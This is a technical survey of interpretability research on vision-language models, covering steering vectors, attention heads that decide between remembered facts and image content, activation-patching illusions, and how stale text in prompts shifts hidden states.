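Removing text-related components from image tokens could also delete information that the model needs. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Song, Lepori and Pavlick, 2026) studied what information image tokens get from a question placed before the image. In models that always put the image first, such as LLaVA, image tokens can't depend on the question.

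They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B simple images of coloured shapes and asked two questions about each, for instance how many shapes are red and how many are blue. A red heart is relevant only to the first question. They subtracted the heart's hidden states under the second question from those under the first and averaged such differences over many images. Since both runs use the same image, the resulting vector represents what changes when the question makes an object relevant, not the object's appearance.

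Adding the vector to an irrelevant object often made the model answer as if that object were relevant. For example, the model answered "2" when asked how many green shapes were in an image that had only one, after Song and colleagues added the vector to a blue cross. For questions like "What is to the left of the green circle?", they subtracted the vector from the correct object and added it to another, and the model named the second object instead. Among questions the model had originally answered correctly, the edits changed the answer as intended about 60% of the time for counting questions and almost always for yes-or-no and position questions.

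Random vectors of the same length worked less well, although strong ones could turn a count of 1 into 0 or a "yes" into a "no", presumably by destroying the object's representation. Song and colleagues therefore kept all steering below the strength at which random vectors began to work. Damage is also a less plausible explanation when steering makes the model count an extra object or name a particular different one than when it only lowers accuracy.

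Vectors from one kind of question mostly worked on the others, except that vectors from position questions transferred poorly to counting. Vectors from the synthetic images also worked on 100 photographs, although Song and colleagues had chosen photographs with few, clearly separated objects.

In later layers, the question also strengthened information about the relevant object's colour and shape. When Song and colleagues froze that object's hidden states from some layer onwards, the model became less confident in the correct answer, even if they froze only the last layers. Freezing stops every update at those positions, so this doesn't isolate the effect of strengthening colour and shape, but it does show that the model keeps using and changing image tokens deep into the network. An edit that treats every influence of text on image tokens as contamination may remove some of these useful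 changes.

### The text-versus-image direction in text-only reasoning

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, removed the direction between text and images from models answering text-only questions. This direction, v, is the average text representation minus the average image representation, rescaled to length 1. The edit removes all or part of each hidden state's component along v. If v only marked whether a token comes from text or an image, removing it should not affect one kind of text question much more than others.

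In Chameleon-7B, a model that represents images and text with tokens from one vocabulary, fully removing v in layer 5 lowered accuracy on written navigation problems by 27.6 points and raised accuracy on logical expressions by 5.6 points. None of 101 random directions produced as large a difference between the two tasks. Removing v could still do more harm only because states extend further along it, so Zhang and colleagues also tested directions that removed the same amount of squared length. Across layers 0 to 7, removing v lowered accuracy by 15.2 points more on navigation than on logic, while the matched directions showed no such difference (−1.9 ± 3.6).

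This is good evidence that Chameleon-7B uses something along v for spatial problems. Restoring the component in the next layer recovered 8.0 of the lost points, but adding a constant multiple of v to all states did not reliably help. The useful signal therefore seems to be in how the component varies between tokens.

It is harder to establish whether training on images created the signal. The same edit lowered navigation accuracy by only 2.0 points in LLaMA-7B, a text-only model with a matching architecture, but a direction taken from one model may mean nothing in another that was trained separately. In the Qwen family, a direction taken from Qwen2.5-VL had a selective effect in the text-only Qwen2.5-7B, with a difference of 18.5 points between the tasks, so training on images can at most have strengthened a signal that already existed there.

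The effect was less clear in some models. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the edit hardly changed navigation, and the evidence for the effect comes from a different pair of tasks. In BAGEL, which both understands and generates images, the edit also lowered the score on GSM8K mathematics questions by 53.6 points. About half of the squared length of BAGEL's hidden states lay along v, mostly because of their average. After centring, which subtracts this average, the share was at most about 3%. An edit without centring therefore shifts all states by a large common amount, which may explain the broad damage.

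How the direction was estimated also mattered. In Chameleon-30B, the direction from the embedding table had no selective effect at any of 19 settings. When Zhang and colleagues instead estimated the direction from hidden states for real images, removing it from the middle layers produced a difference of 33.2 points. In BAGEL, by contrast, a probe using only a direction from the part of the model that processes input images reached 73% accuracy, but removing that direction had no selective effect.

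These results weaken the assumption that a direction separating or linking text and images carries no meaning of its own. They don't directly contradict Saini and colleagues, who edited image tokens instead of text and removed directions along which text varies, not the difference between text and images.

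## Steering between remembered facts and the image

Edits that reduce hallucination treat a model's expectations as a source of error, but some questions call for those expectations. Given a picture of a blue strawberry, a model should answer "blue" when asked the color of that strawberry and "red" when asked the color of strawberries in general. Researchers have used such pictures to study what makes a model answer from the image or from remembered facts. They have changed which source it uses either by adding vectors to its hidden states or by switching off attention heads.

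### Images that contradict common knowledge

In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) define the prior as a model's knowledge of objects from training. They built Visual CounterFact, a dataset of images that contradict this knowledge. For colour, they took pictures of 575 objects on white backgrounds and changed only the object's hue, which preserved its texture and shading. For size, they placed two objects on a common baseline and enlarged the one that is smaller in reality, so that a fly might appear bigger than a strawberry. This produced 877 images with altered sizes.

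LLaVA-NeXT, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro, all with about 7 billion parameters, were shown pictures with altered colours. When asked "What color is this strawberry?", they named the altered colour in 82 to 84% of cases. When asked "What color are most strawberries?", their accuracy was 84 to 87% with the original pictures but only 38 to 47% with the altered ones. The models often answered from the image rather than from memory, even though the question was about strawberries in general.

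Golovanevsky and colleagues then applied the logit lens to the last token's hidden state in every layer. With the "most" question and an altered picture, the remembered colour became more probable in LLaVA-NeXT's middle and later layers, until the image's colour overtook it near the final layer. With the "this" question, the image's colour was more probable from the middle layers onwards. They conclude that models rely on memory first and switch to the image in the middle to late layers.

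Many answers don't follow this pattern. With the "most" question, the lead changed at least once for 58% of the altered colour images in LLaVA-NeXT, but for only 25% in Qwen2-VL and 11% in Janus-Pro. In Janus-Pro, the lead changed more often towards the remembered colour than towards the image.

### Adding the difference between two questions

To control the choice, Golovanevsky and colleagues ran the model on each altered image with both questions and computed a mean-difference vector for every layer l:

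s_l = average of h_l(image, "this" question) − h_l(image, "most" question),

where h_l is the hidden state of the last token. Adding s_l pushes the model towards the image, and subtracting it pushes the model towards memory. They applied the vectors in 4 to 12 consecutive layers, depending on the model and task. The table shows how many answers changed as intended.

| Model | Attribute | Memory to image (%) | Image to memory (%) |
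|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | Colour | 89.9 | 57.2 |
| | Size | 66.9 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2-VL | Colour | 93.6 | 56.8 |
| | Size | 85.5 | 52.4 |
| Janus-Pro | Colour | 94.0 | 46.3 |
| | Size | 71.4 | 45.2 |

The abstract gives only the averages for steering towards the image, 92.5% for colour and 74.6% for size. The averages for steering towards remembered facts are 53.4% and 41.7%. These percentages cover only inputs that the model got wrong before steering, so they don't measure how many correct answers the same vector would make wrong. The paper doesn't describe any separate test images, although averaging over hundreds of examples limits the influence of any single one.

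Steering affected attention more than changing the question did. In LLaVA-NeXT, replacing "most" with "this" raised the share of attention on image tokens by up to 13 percentage points, while adding the vectors raised it by up to 40. Steering may have had the larger effect because it was applied in each of layers 16 to 19. The hidden state in layer 19 already includes the shift from the three layers before it, so adding the full difference in every layer could move the state about four times as far as changing the question does. A comparison with random vectors of the same length would show how much of the effect depends on the direction.

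It is also unclear what the vector represents, because two explanations predict the same answers. The vector may change how much the model relies on the image over remembered facts. But one of the two questions asks about a single object and the other about a whole category, so the vector may instead make the model treat a general question as one about the strawberry in the image.

### How this differs from stale text

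This experiment is a close precedent for work on stale text, such as an outdated description in the prompt. Gong and colleagues likewise keep the image fixed, change the text and compare the hidden states. But the model can copy the wrong answer from a stale sentence, whereas the colour of strawberries has to come from its weights.

Another difference is that the correct answer in *Pixels Versus Priors* changes with the question, so much of the difference between the hidden states is legitimate. With stale text, the question and the correct answer stay the same, and the shift towards the outdated answer is an error. Finally, *Pixels Versus Priors* adds the same vector to every state instead of removing a component from each.

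### Heads that favour memory or the image

Other researchers have looked for the parts of the network that determine whether the model follows remembered facts or the image when the two conflict. Each attention head adds to the hidden state a weighted sum of information from the current and earlier positions. LLaVA-NeXT has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, 1,024 in total.

*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Ortu, Jin et al., 2025) pairs pictures of implausible scenes with sentences for the model to complete. For a wolf howling at the sun, the sentence is "The wolf is howling at the". LLaVA-NeXT gives "moon" a probability of 78% without the picture. With the picture, "moon" falls to 17% and "sun" reaches 26%. When the model saw the pictures, the remembered word scored higher than the image's word in only 27% of 436 such examples.

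The researchers applied the logit lens to the output of every attention head and selected the 20 heads that most favoured the remembered word and the 20 that most favoured the word matching the image. The image-favouring heads placed about 60% of their attention on image tokens, compared with 22% for the average head. At the last token position, the researchers multiplied the image attention of the image-favouring heads by 1 − λ and the text attention of the memory-favouring heads by 1 + λ.

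With λ between −3 and 3, Ortu and colleagues could raise the share of examples in which the remembered word scored higher from 27% to 74%, or lower it to 16%. In Gemma3-12B, the share rose as high as 83%, from a starting value that the paper gives as 24% in one place and 18% in another. Applying the same edit to 100 random heads had little effect. When they repeated the selection on the colour images of Visual CounterFact, 13 of the 20 image-favouring heads in LLaVA-NeXT were the same, whereas two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one on average.

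However, this score compares only two words. At λ = 3, the average rank of the remembered word among all possible next tokens in LLaVA-NeXT dropped from 3rd to 31st, so in some cases the model would have written neither word. This setting also multiplies the image attention by −2, which makes a head subtract image information instead of ignoring it. Ortu and colleagues argue that the heads specifically resolve conflicts, because switching off their image attention left POPE accuracy unchanged. But they ran that test at λ = 1, which sets the attention to zero, not at the strength with the largest effects.

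### Memory as an exception to the image

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, studied 469 of the altered colour images in five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters. They asked either what colour "this" object is or what colour it "usually" is, and used activation patching, which copies part of the network's internal state from one run into another. For each head, they copied its output at the last token and computed a restoration score:

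R = (Δ_patched − Δ_target) / (Δ_source − Δ_target).

Δ is the remembered colour's score minus the score of the colour in the image. Suppose Δ is 4 with the "usually" question and −4 with the "this" question. If copying one head's output from the first run into the second raises Δ from −4 to −2, then R is 2/8 = 0.25, and the head accounts for a quarter of the difference between the runs.

Lietzow and colleagues identified 2.5 to 4.8% of the heads as important, mostly in the second half of the network. Setting the outputs of these heads to zero at the last token turned 68 to 96% of the remembered answers into the image's answer, but changed only 0.8 to 7.5% of the answers that already followed the image. They conclude that the model follows the image by default and that these heads are necessary for answering from memory. Among them, "routing" heads control which information reaches the last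 token, and "writing" heads add the answer word to that token's state.

The result applies only to images for which a model answered both questions as expected. When asked for the usual colour, LLaVA-NeXT gave the remembered one for 21.7% of the altered images, so at most about 100 images could qualify. For most of the others, memory did not override the image, and we can't tell why from this experiment.

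The study also appears to reverse the order that Golovanevsky and colleagues found. Copying the whole hidden state from the "this" run was enough to change half of the answers 3 to 19 layers earlier than copying in the other direction, which Lietzow and colleagues take as a sign that visual information arrives first. But the logit lens shows which word scores higher at a given layer, while patching tests whether a state is enough to determine the final answer. A state may therefore be enough to produce "blue" as the final answer while the lens still ranks "red" higher.

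### A false number in the prompt

*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Rudman et al., 2026) is the closest of these studies to the case of stale text, because it puts the false information in the prompt. The researchers showed models images whose objects they could count correctly, then overstated the number, for example by asking for a description of "the 4 waterlilies" when there were three. With more than four objects, the models described the false number in up to 80 or 90% of cases.

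They switched off one head at a time by replacing its output at every position with its average over the sequence. They ranked the heads by how many answers switching each one off corrected, then switched off the top-ranked heads together. The random heads in the table come from the same layers.

| Model | Heads off | False number, unedited (%) | False number, random heads off (%) | False number, selected heads off (%) | True number, unedited (%) | True number, selected heads off (%) |
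|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 10 | 42.6 | 37.8 | 1.4 | 45.7 | 77.8 |
| Qwen2-VL | 3 | 56.5 | 54.6 | 3.2 | 37.7 | 70.7 |
| Janus-Pro | 10 | 64.1 | 58.3 | 10.2 | 30.5 | 70.9 |

Switching off the same heads also reduced errors on prompts that name the wrong colour, such as "Describe the purple banana" for a picture of a yellow one. Errors fell from 99% to 5% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 80% to 20% in Qwen2-VL and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro. This is a stronger test than the one on counting, because Rudman and colleagues hadn't chosen the heads for their effect on colour. Scores on POPE and MM-Vet changed by less than two points.

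Many of these heads are in the first layer, including seven of the top ten in LLaVA-OneVision and five in Qwen2-VL. These two models use the same language model with different vision encoders, and they share half of their top ten heads, so the copying probably originates in the language model. Heads this early are unlikely to compare the text with a finished interpretation of the image. They may help the model represent the number in the prompt. If so, switching them off would have much the same effect as deleting the number.

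The number of heads switched off can be critical. In Qwen2-VL, switching off three corrected 67% of the false answers, but switching off ten corrected only 3%, presumably because it impaired the model's ability to produce any answer.

In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) similarly examined captions that contradict the image. They multiplied the output of a single attention head at the last token by factors from −10 to 10. Ortu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that particular heads influence whether a model reports the image or the caption.

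### How often models follow a prior

In the colour experiments, models usually followed the image, but other pictures more often lead to the opposite error, where a model answers from memory. In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) collected 4,500 multiple-choice questions about images of rare but possible scenes. Because answers from memory differ between models, the researchers first asked each model the questions without the images. They then measured how often the model kept its first answer when shown the image, leaving out questions it had answered correctly without it.

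GPT-5.5 kept the answer it had given without the image in 26% of cases, Gemini 3 Flash in 29% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 30%. All three now have successors. The 21 open models ranged from 30% for InternVL3.5-38B to 72% for the smallest LLaVA-OneVision. GPT-5.5 answered 70% of these questions correctly, so about 87% of its errors repeated the answer it had given without the image. Errors spread evenly over the three wrong options would have repeated that answer a third of the time.

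Larger models mostly resisted their priors better in Ma and colleagues' overall results, although the paper says they do not. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, for example, the rate fell from 63% at 3 billion parameters to 37% at 72 billion. The paper's claim fits the results for some categories of question better than the overall results. The rate was highest for science and mathematics and lowest for physical properties, which may help explain why models so often follow the image in experiments on colour.

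On Qwen3-VL-8B, asking the model to focus on the image reduced the rate only from 42.7% to 40.6%, and asking it to reason step by step raised it to 47.7%. Increasing attention to all image tokens left the rate almost unchanged, at 42.1%.

### Visual evidence that the answer ignores

A model that can't make out the relevant detail may also fall back on its first guess, so these rates don't show whether it had the correct information. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Encoded but Unused* with questions about colour, material and shape, using more than 6,000 photographs and two models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

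They applied the logit lens to the image tokens covering the object and checked how high the correct word, such as "yellow", ranked among the alternatives. A classifier combined these rankings across all layers to detect whether the tokens contained evidence for the correct answer, and a second classifier checked for evidence of the object itself. The classifiers detected both kinds of evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

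The classifiers can be wrong, so Veikherman and colleagues also derived a lower bound. Let μ be the true share of errors with encoded evidence, m the share of errors in which the classifiers find none, and m₀ the share in which they would find none if the evidence really were absent. Errors without evidence alone contribute (1 − μ)m₀ to m, so

m ≥ (1 − μ)m₀, and therefore μ ≥ 1 − m/m₀.

Because m₀ is unknown, it is estimated by making the object harder to see, for instance by blurring it, and assuming that the classifiers would miss truly absent evidence at least as often as evidence that is hard to see. The resulting lower bounds are 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

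This assumption may fail if the lens picks up associations between words. An image token for a banana might favour "yellow" only because bananas are usually yellow. In a further test, increasing attention to the object corrected errors with detected evidence twice as often as errors without it, which suggests that the classifiers find something the model can use. However, the results cover all errors about these attributes, not only those caused by a prior.

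When the image conflicts with a prior, switching off heads gives more direct evidence that the model has the visual information. When Lietzow and colleagues removed the memory heads, the models named the colour in the image, and when Rudman and colleagues removed the copying heads, the models gave the true number in most answers. The visual information must have been available in these cases. But both teams had selected images that the models could describe correctly when asked directly, so their results don't show how common such cases are.

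### Heads and directions

An account in terms of heads identifies which parts of the network move information and where they read it. An account in terms of directions describes what has changed in the hidden state that later layers receive. The two are compatible because each head adds its output to that state. If two prompts end with the same token, the difference d between their final-position states in some layer is the sum of all earlier changes in the outputs of heads and MLPs:

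d = Σ Δa_j + Σ Δm_l,

where Δa_j is the change in the output of head j and Δm_l the change in the output of the MLP in layer l. The component along a direction v splits in the same way:

v·d = Σ v·Δa_j + Σ v·Δm_l.

Suppose this component is 10 and three heads contribute 3 each. Either switching off these heads or removing v would then eliminate most of the shift, and both accounts would be correct. If 100 heads contributed 0.1 each, removing v would still eliminate most of the shift, but switching off any three heads would barely change it. Conversely, three heads might write "red" for strawberries and "yellow" for bananas along different directions. Switching off those heads would then affect every object, but removing a single direction would not.

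This may also explain what the vectors in *Pixels Versus Priors* contain. Averaging over hundreds of objects largely cancels the individual colour words and keeps what the examples share, such as a signal to read from the image. The vector would then resemble the output of routing heads more than that of writing heads, which fits the increase in image attention after steering. Researchers could test this by calculating how much each head contributes to the vector, switching off the largest contributors, and adding back only the lost component along the vector. If that restored the original answers, it would indicate that these heads influence the choice between memory and the image through this direction.

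## When an edit works through a direction the model does not use

An edit along a direction can change a model's answer as intended even if the model does not normally use that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* for activation patching, a common test of what a hidden state causes. Much of their argument also applies to projection removal.

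### Copying a whole state

Activation patching requires two inputs that differ in the concept under study, such as a picture with a dog and the same picture without it. The researcher runs the model on one input, the source, and stores its hidden state s at some layer and position. The researcher then runs the model on the other input, the base, but replaces its hidden state b at that layer and position with s. If the answer changes to the one for the source, s contains information that the later layers can use to tell the two inputs apart.

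*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) applies this to an image model that counts objects. It compares runs on two images, one with a single object and one with that object plus another. Copying the additional object's token into the one-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2, but only in early layers. In the middle layers, copying the shared object's token from the one-object run into the two-object run changed the answer from 2 to 1, so by then this token must have held information about the whole image.

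*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) notes that such results depend on which inputs the researcher chooses, how much of the state they copy, and how they measure the output. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, recommends also deleting the state, testing new kinds of prompts, and patching unrelated states as a control.

### Copying along one direction

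To test a single direction v, researchers copy only the component along it:

b′ = b + (v·s − v·b)v.

For a subspace with projector P, the formula is b′ = b + P(s − b). Although the rest of the state stays as it was in the base run, a change in the answer does not by itself show that v represents the concept.

Makelov and colleagues point out that the patch works whenever the two inputs differ along v and a change along v affects the output. One part of v can meet the first condition while an unrelated part meets the second.

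Suppose one component of a network holds two numbers, each along its own direction. The first is 3 if the picture shows a dog and −3 if it doesn't, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for every picture, but if it changed, the network would add twice its value to the score for "yes, there is a dog". Makelov and colleagues call the first direction "causally disconnected" and the second "dormant". The rest of the network contributes 4 to the score for pictures with a dog and −4 for pictures without one, and the model answers "yes" if the total is positive.

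Now take v = (1/√2, 1/√2) and patch from a picture with a dog into one without. The components along v are 3/√2 and −3/√2, so

b′ = (−3, 0) + (6/√2)(1/√2, 1/√2) = (−3, 0) + (3, 3) = (0, 3).

The score is now −4 + 2 × 3 = 2, and the model outputs "yes". The table compares this with other patches between the same two pictures.

| Patched | Resulting state | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−3, 0) | −4 |
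| First number | (3, 0) | −4 |
| Second number | (−3, 0) | −4 |
| Both numbers | (3, 0) | −4 |
| Along (1/√2, 1/√2) | (0, 3) | 2 |
| Along (1/√2, −1/√2) | (0, −3) | −10 |

Copying both numbers has no effect, so the component plays no part in the model's normal answer. When the patch is applied only along v, the difference in the first number determines how far the state moves. Part of that movement changes the second number, which affects the output. The effect is strongest when v weights both numbers equally.

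### Finding the repeated name

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small. Given "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Earlier research found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributes little.

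The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction such that patching along it changes the output as desired. They fitted one direction inside the MLP of layer 8 and another in the hidden state after that layer, then tested both on new names and sentence templates.

The MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 intermediate activations to 768, so it ignores a space of at least 2,304 dimensions, called its null space. Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction in the null space and patched along what remained. No part of the hidden state is irrelevant to all later layers, so for a direction in the hidden state they kept the part that the three main name-copying heads read.

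The first measure in the table is how much the patch reduces the model's preference for the correct name, where 100% means the preference has disappeared on average. The second is how often the patched model writes the repeated name.

| Patched | Preference reduced by (%) | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8.0 | 0.0 |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Only the part that the output matrix reads | 13.5 | 0.2 |
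| Whole hidden state | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Direction in the hidden state | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Only the part that the three heads read | 127.5 | 63.1 |

The direction in the MLP behaves much like v in the example. It has a clear effect, while copying the whole MLP slightly strengthens the correct answer. Without its null-space part, the MLP direction loses most of its effect. The direction in the hidden state keeps most of its effect without that part, and it has a cosine of 0.78 with the direction to which the name-copying heads are most sensitive.

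Two further tests suggest that the effect depends on the MLP's position in the model rather than on what it computes. When Makelov and colleagues gave a copy of the MLP random weights, DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect. The problem also remained when they used 100 dimensions instead of one, and the patch in the MLP reduced the preference by 62% and changed 13% of the answers.

### Changing a fact

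In a second experiment, the researchers patched GPT-2 XL's activations from "The Colosseum is in" into "The Eiffel Tower is in" to try to make it answer "Rome". They fitted a separate direction in the MLP for each pair of facts. Patching along these directions often worked, but copying all of the MLP's activations, or only the part of the direction that affects the MLP's output, had almost no effect.

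They also studied ROME, a method that changes a fact by editing an MLP's output matrix. In layers 20 to 35, an edit of the form x − (v·x)v closely reproduced its effect. This edit removes the projection onto v if v has length 1, but here v could have any length, so the edit could overshoot as ProjectAway does. The edit's success score is 1 when the model is certain of the new fact. Without the null-space part of v, the score stayed below 0.001. A successful edit doesn't show where the model stores a fact, which may explain why other researchers had managed to change facts in layers that didn't seem to store them.

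Makelov and colleagues recommend working with hidden states rather than inside MLPs, since every earlier component has to pass its information through the hidden state. They also recommend checking which parts of the network write to a direction and which read from it, as well as testing whether the final answer changes.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind REVIS that includes developers of DAS, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. In their view, these effects reflect how a network distributes information over many numbers. Inputs can cause variation in directions that later layers ignore, and a direction that represents a concept may well include some of that variation.

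Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a small network from the original paper. It turns an input x into three numbers (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals x. Makelov and colleagues regard the third number's direction, (0, 0, 1), as the real route and (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) as an illusory direction. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along either direction gives an output of 5. But the part of (0, 0, 1) that affects the output is only (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that patching with this vector gives 1.8, or 20% of the effect, so the supposedly real direction would fail the test.

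However, this calculation uses a vector shorter than 1, whereas the patching formula assumes length 1. After rescaling, the patch gives the full 5. Similarly, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect without rescaling and 100% with it. Neither version of the test identifies the third number as the real route, because this network's output depends on only one direction, (0, 2, 1), and the test reduces every candidate to that direction. The output matrix in GPT-2 Small reads up to 768 directions, so the test can distinguish between candidates there.

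Wu and colleagues also consider the experimental evidence weak. GPT-2 Small solves the name task 91.6% of the time, but editing along the direction in the MLP changed only 4.2% of its answers. The preference measure can exaggerate small changes, because a drop in the correct name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% counts as a reduction of about 50%. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components usually share a signal, so three shifts of this size would be enough to change the answer. On factual recall, Wu and colleagues object that fitting and testing a direction on the same pair of facts shows only that DAS can make the model return the source's answer.

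When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, applying DAS to the hidden state changed 70% of the answers, and applying it to the MLP changed 4%. They don't dispute the measurements, but they disagree with Makelov and colleagues about what the MLP result means. In the two-number example, we can say either that the component does nothing or that (1/√2, 1/√2) and (1/√2, −1/√2) both carry the concept to the output and cancel out. Makelov and colleagues concede that cancellation is possible but think it unlikely to occur in so many MLPs, especially since even random weights produce the effect. Patching alone can't show which description is right, because both predict the same results.

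### When a part has more effect than the whole

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) offer a way to measure the problem without deciding what counts as an illusion. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of patching orthogonal parts of a state add up to the effect of patching the whole state. Patching one part can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole only if patching the rest has an opposing effect. In the example, the two diagonal directions change the score by +6 and −6, which add up to 0. In GPT-2 Small, patching even the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine had a larger effect than patching the whole hidden state.

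Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most such excesses to training. Trained with its usual loss, which keeps falling as the effect grows, DAS found a direction in the last state of Qwen2.5-0.5B that moved the output three times as far as replacing the entire input did. When they instead trained DAS to match the natural effect, the result came close to that effect across fourteen models. They recommend always reporting the effect of patching the whole state for comparison.

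Mean differences and SVDs depend only on the hidden states, so they are not biased towards directions with exaggerated effects in this way. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) defends its own subspaces with a similar argument. But researchers usually choose the layer, rank or strength based on the results, as Yang and colleagues did for Nullu, which reintroduces some of the same bias.

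### What carries over to projection removal

Projection removal sets the component along v to zero instead of copying it from another run. In the two-number example, removing v = (1/√2, 1/√2) changes the state for a dog from (3, 0) to (1.5, −1.5) and the state for no dog from (−3, 0) to (−1.5, 1.5). The score for the dog picture falls from 4 to 1, and the score for the picture without a dog rises from −4 to −1. The model becomes less certain about both pictures, as if it had lost information about dogs, even though setting both numbers to zero would not change either score.

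Removing (1/√2, −1/√2) has the opposite effect and moves the scores to 7 and −7. So a removal that improves a model's answers may do so by letting information the model normally ignores reach the output, rather than by eliminating a harmful influence.

Removing a direction also deletes whatever value all states share along it, unless the method first subtracts the average, as LEACE does. Patching keeps that shared value. If the second number were always 5 instead of 0, patching it would still do nothing, but removing it would lower every score by 10.

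Most edits of generative models in the earlier sections act on hidden states, so the edited direction is unlikely to have no effect on later layers. But some directions may affect those layers only weakly, so the edits need controls. Amnesic probing compares its results with those from removing random directions, and Gong and colleagues compare theirs with those from a subspace fitted to shuffled pairs.

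Researchers can also check whether edited states still resemble natural ones. In the example, patching sets the second number to 3, a value it never has in a normal run. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that patching along mean differences, reconstruction by sparse autoencoders and a version of DAS all moved states away from their natural distribution. Such a shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate an unused pathway or change behaviour that the experiment doesn't test. Researchers can't determine which of these has happened from the distance alone.

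### Many vectors with the same effect

The disconnected part of a steering vector has no effect on the output. In the example, adding (3, 3) to a state changes the output exactly as much as adding (0, 3), so we can't tell from the output which vector someone added. The dormant direction (0, 1) also works as a steering vector, although the states don't vary along it from picture to picture.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this is a general property of steering. For small changes, a vector v changes the word scores by Jv, where the matrix J gives the sensitivity of each score to each entry of the state. If Jn = 0 for some nonzero vector n, then v and v + n have the same effect. Whether such an n exists depends on the model, since J has many more rows than columns and could be sensitive to every direction.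 Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that 86 to 94% of directions have no effect, but they derive this from how much the states vary, not from J.

In tests on two text-only models and five traits, such as formality and politeness, adding a random direction at right angles to v changed classifiers' ratings of the steered text by an average of only about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. A second test compared mean-difference vectors with principal components. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the ratings differed by no more than about 0.25 standard deviations. However, the ratings would also be similar if neither vector had much effect.

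Outputs with similar ratings can still differ. When the added direction was as long as v, it changed the next-word scores 54 to 84% as much as v did in Llama-3.1-8B, and 85 to 105% as much in Qwen2.5-3B. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that this change was smaller than the difference between steering with v and steering with a random vector of the same length. However, v and a random vector are nearly at right angles, so the distance between them is about √2 times their length. If the output responded equally to all directions, the change from the added direction would be about 0.71 times that difference. In Qwen, it was 0.67 to 0.73 times.

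The experiments therefore support only the conclusion that different vectors can do equally well on a single measure of behaviour. A low CHAIR score, for example, doesn't show that a vector is the direction the model itself uses for truthfulness.

### Steering across prompts and images

A vector that represents a concept should also work on inputs unlike those used to compute it. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) computed vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven had the intended effect on average, but they often pointed in different directions and often had the opposite effect on individual inputs. Steering worked better when the differences between the paired states were more similar, which researchers can check before they steer.

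There is less evidence for vision-language models. *SteerVLM* (2025) tests reworded instructions for only three steering targets. Song and colleagues used vectors to mark an object as relevant. These vectors mostly worked on other kinds of question too, but they usually worked best on the kind they were derived from.

*Line of Sight* (2025) covers more concepts, using 50 vectors, each representing the difference between two randomly chosen classes of images. Adding a vector to the image tokens could make the model describe a picture of one class as if it showed the other, across varied questions. The evaluation also scores coherence, so a vector can't score well by making the model produce nonsense.

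*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) tests emotion vectors on three models and two face datasets. In Qwen3-VL, adding an emotion's vector to the image tokens raised the average log-probability of that emotion by 5.34 on one dataset and 4.96 on the other. The other emotions became less likely on average, and subtracting the vector reversed the pattern. The other two models showed the same selective reversal. The study also tests random and orthogonal vectors of the same length, so the size of the change alone can't explain the effect. But these comparisons can't rule out a dormant direction, one the model doesn't normally use, because adding it could also raise one emotion's probability and subtracting it could lower it.

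## Prior Directions: how stale text shifts the model's state

Text in a prompt can go out of date. For instance, a program that operates a computer from screenshots may keep a note of where a button was, and the note becomes wrong when the window changes. Gong and colleagues gave vision-language models such notes with current screenshots that call for a different answer. They measured how the notes shift the models' hidden states and whether the shifts follow the same few directions across screenshots. They call the leading directions Prior Directions, where a prior is the expectation that a stale sentence creates.

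### A note about an earlier screen

The test has 1,257 multiple-choice questions about screenshots from ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark in which models locate buttons, menus and other elements in high-resolution images of professional software. Each question gives an instruction and four candidate regions, and the model answers with a letter from A to D. Gong and colleagues change one sentence of context and keep the screenshot, instruction and candidates fixed.

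Suppose the instruction is to open the export menu, which is in the upper right of the current screenshot, and the lower left is one of the wrong candidates. The stale prompt then adds the sentence "The earlier screen established that the target was in the lower left region." The sentence may well be true of the earlier screen, but the correct answer is still the upper right.

Any added text might disturb the model a little, so one control prompt replaces the stale text with an irrelevant sentence about other interface controls, application settings or layout preferences. A second control prompt has no added sentence.

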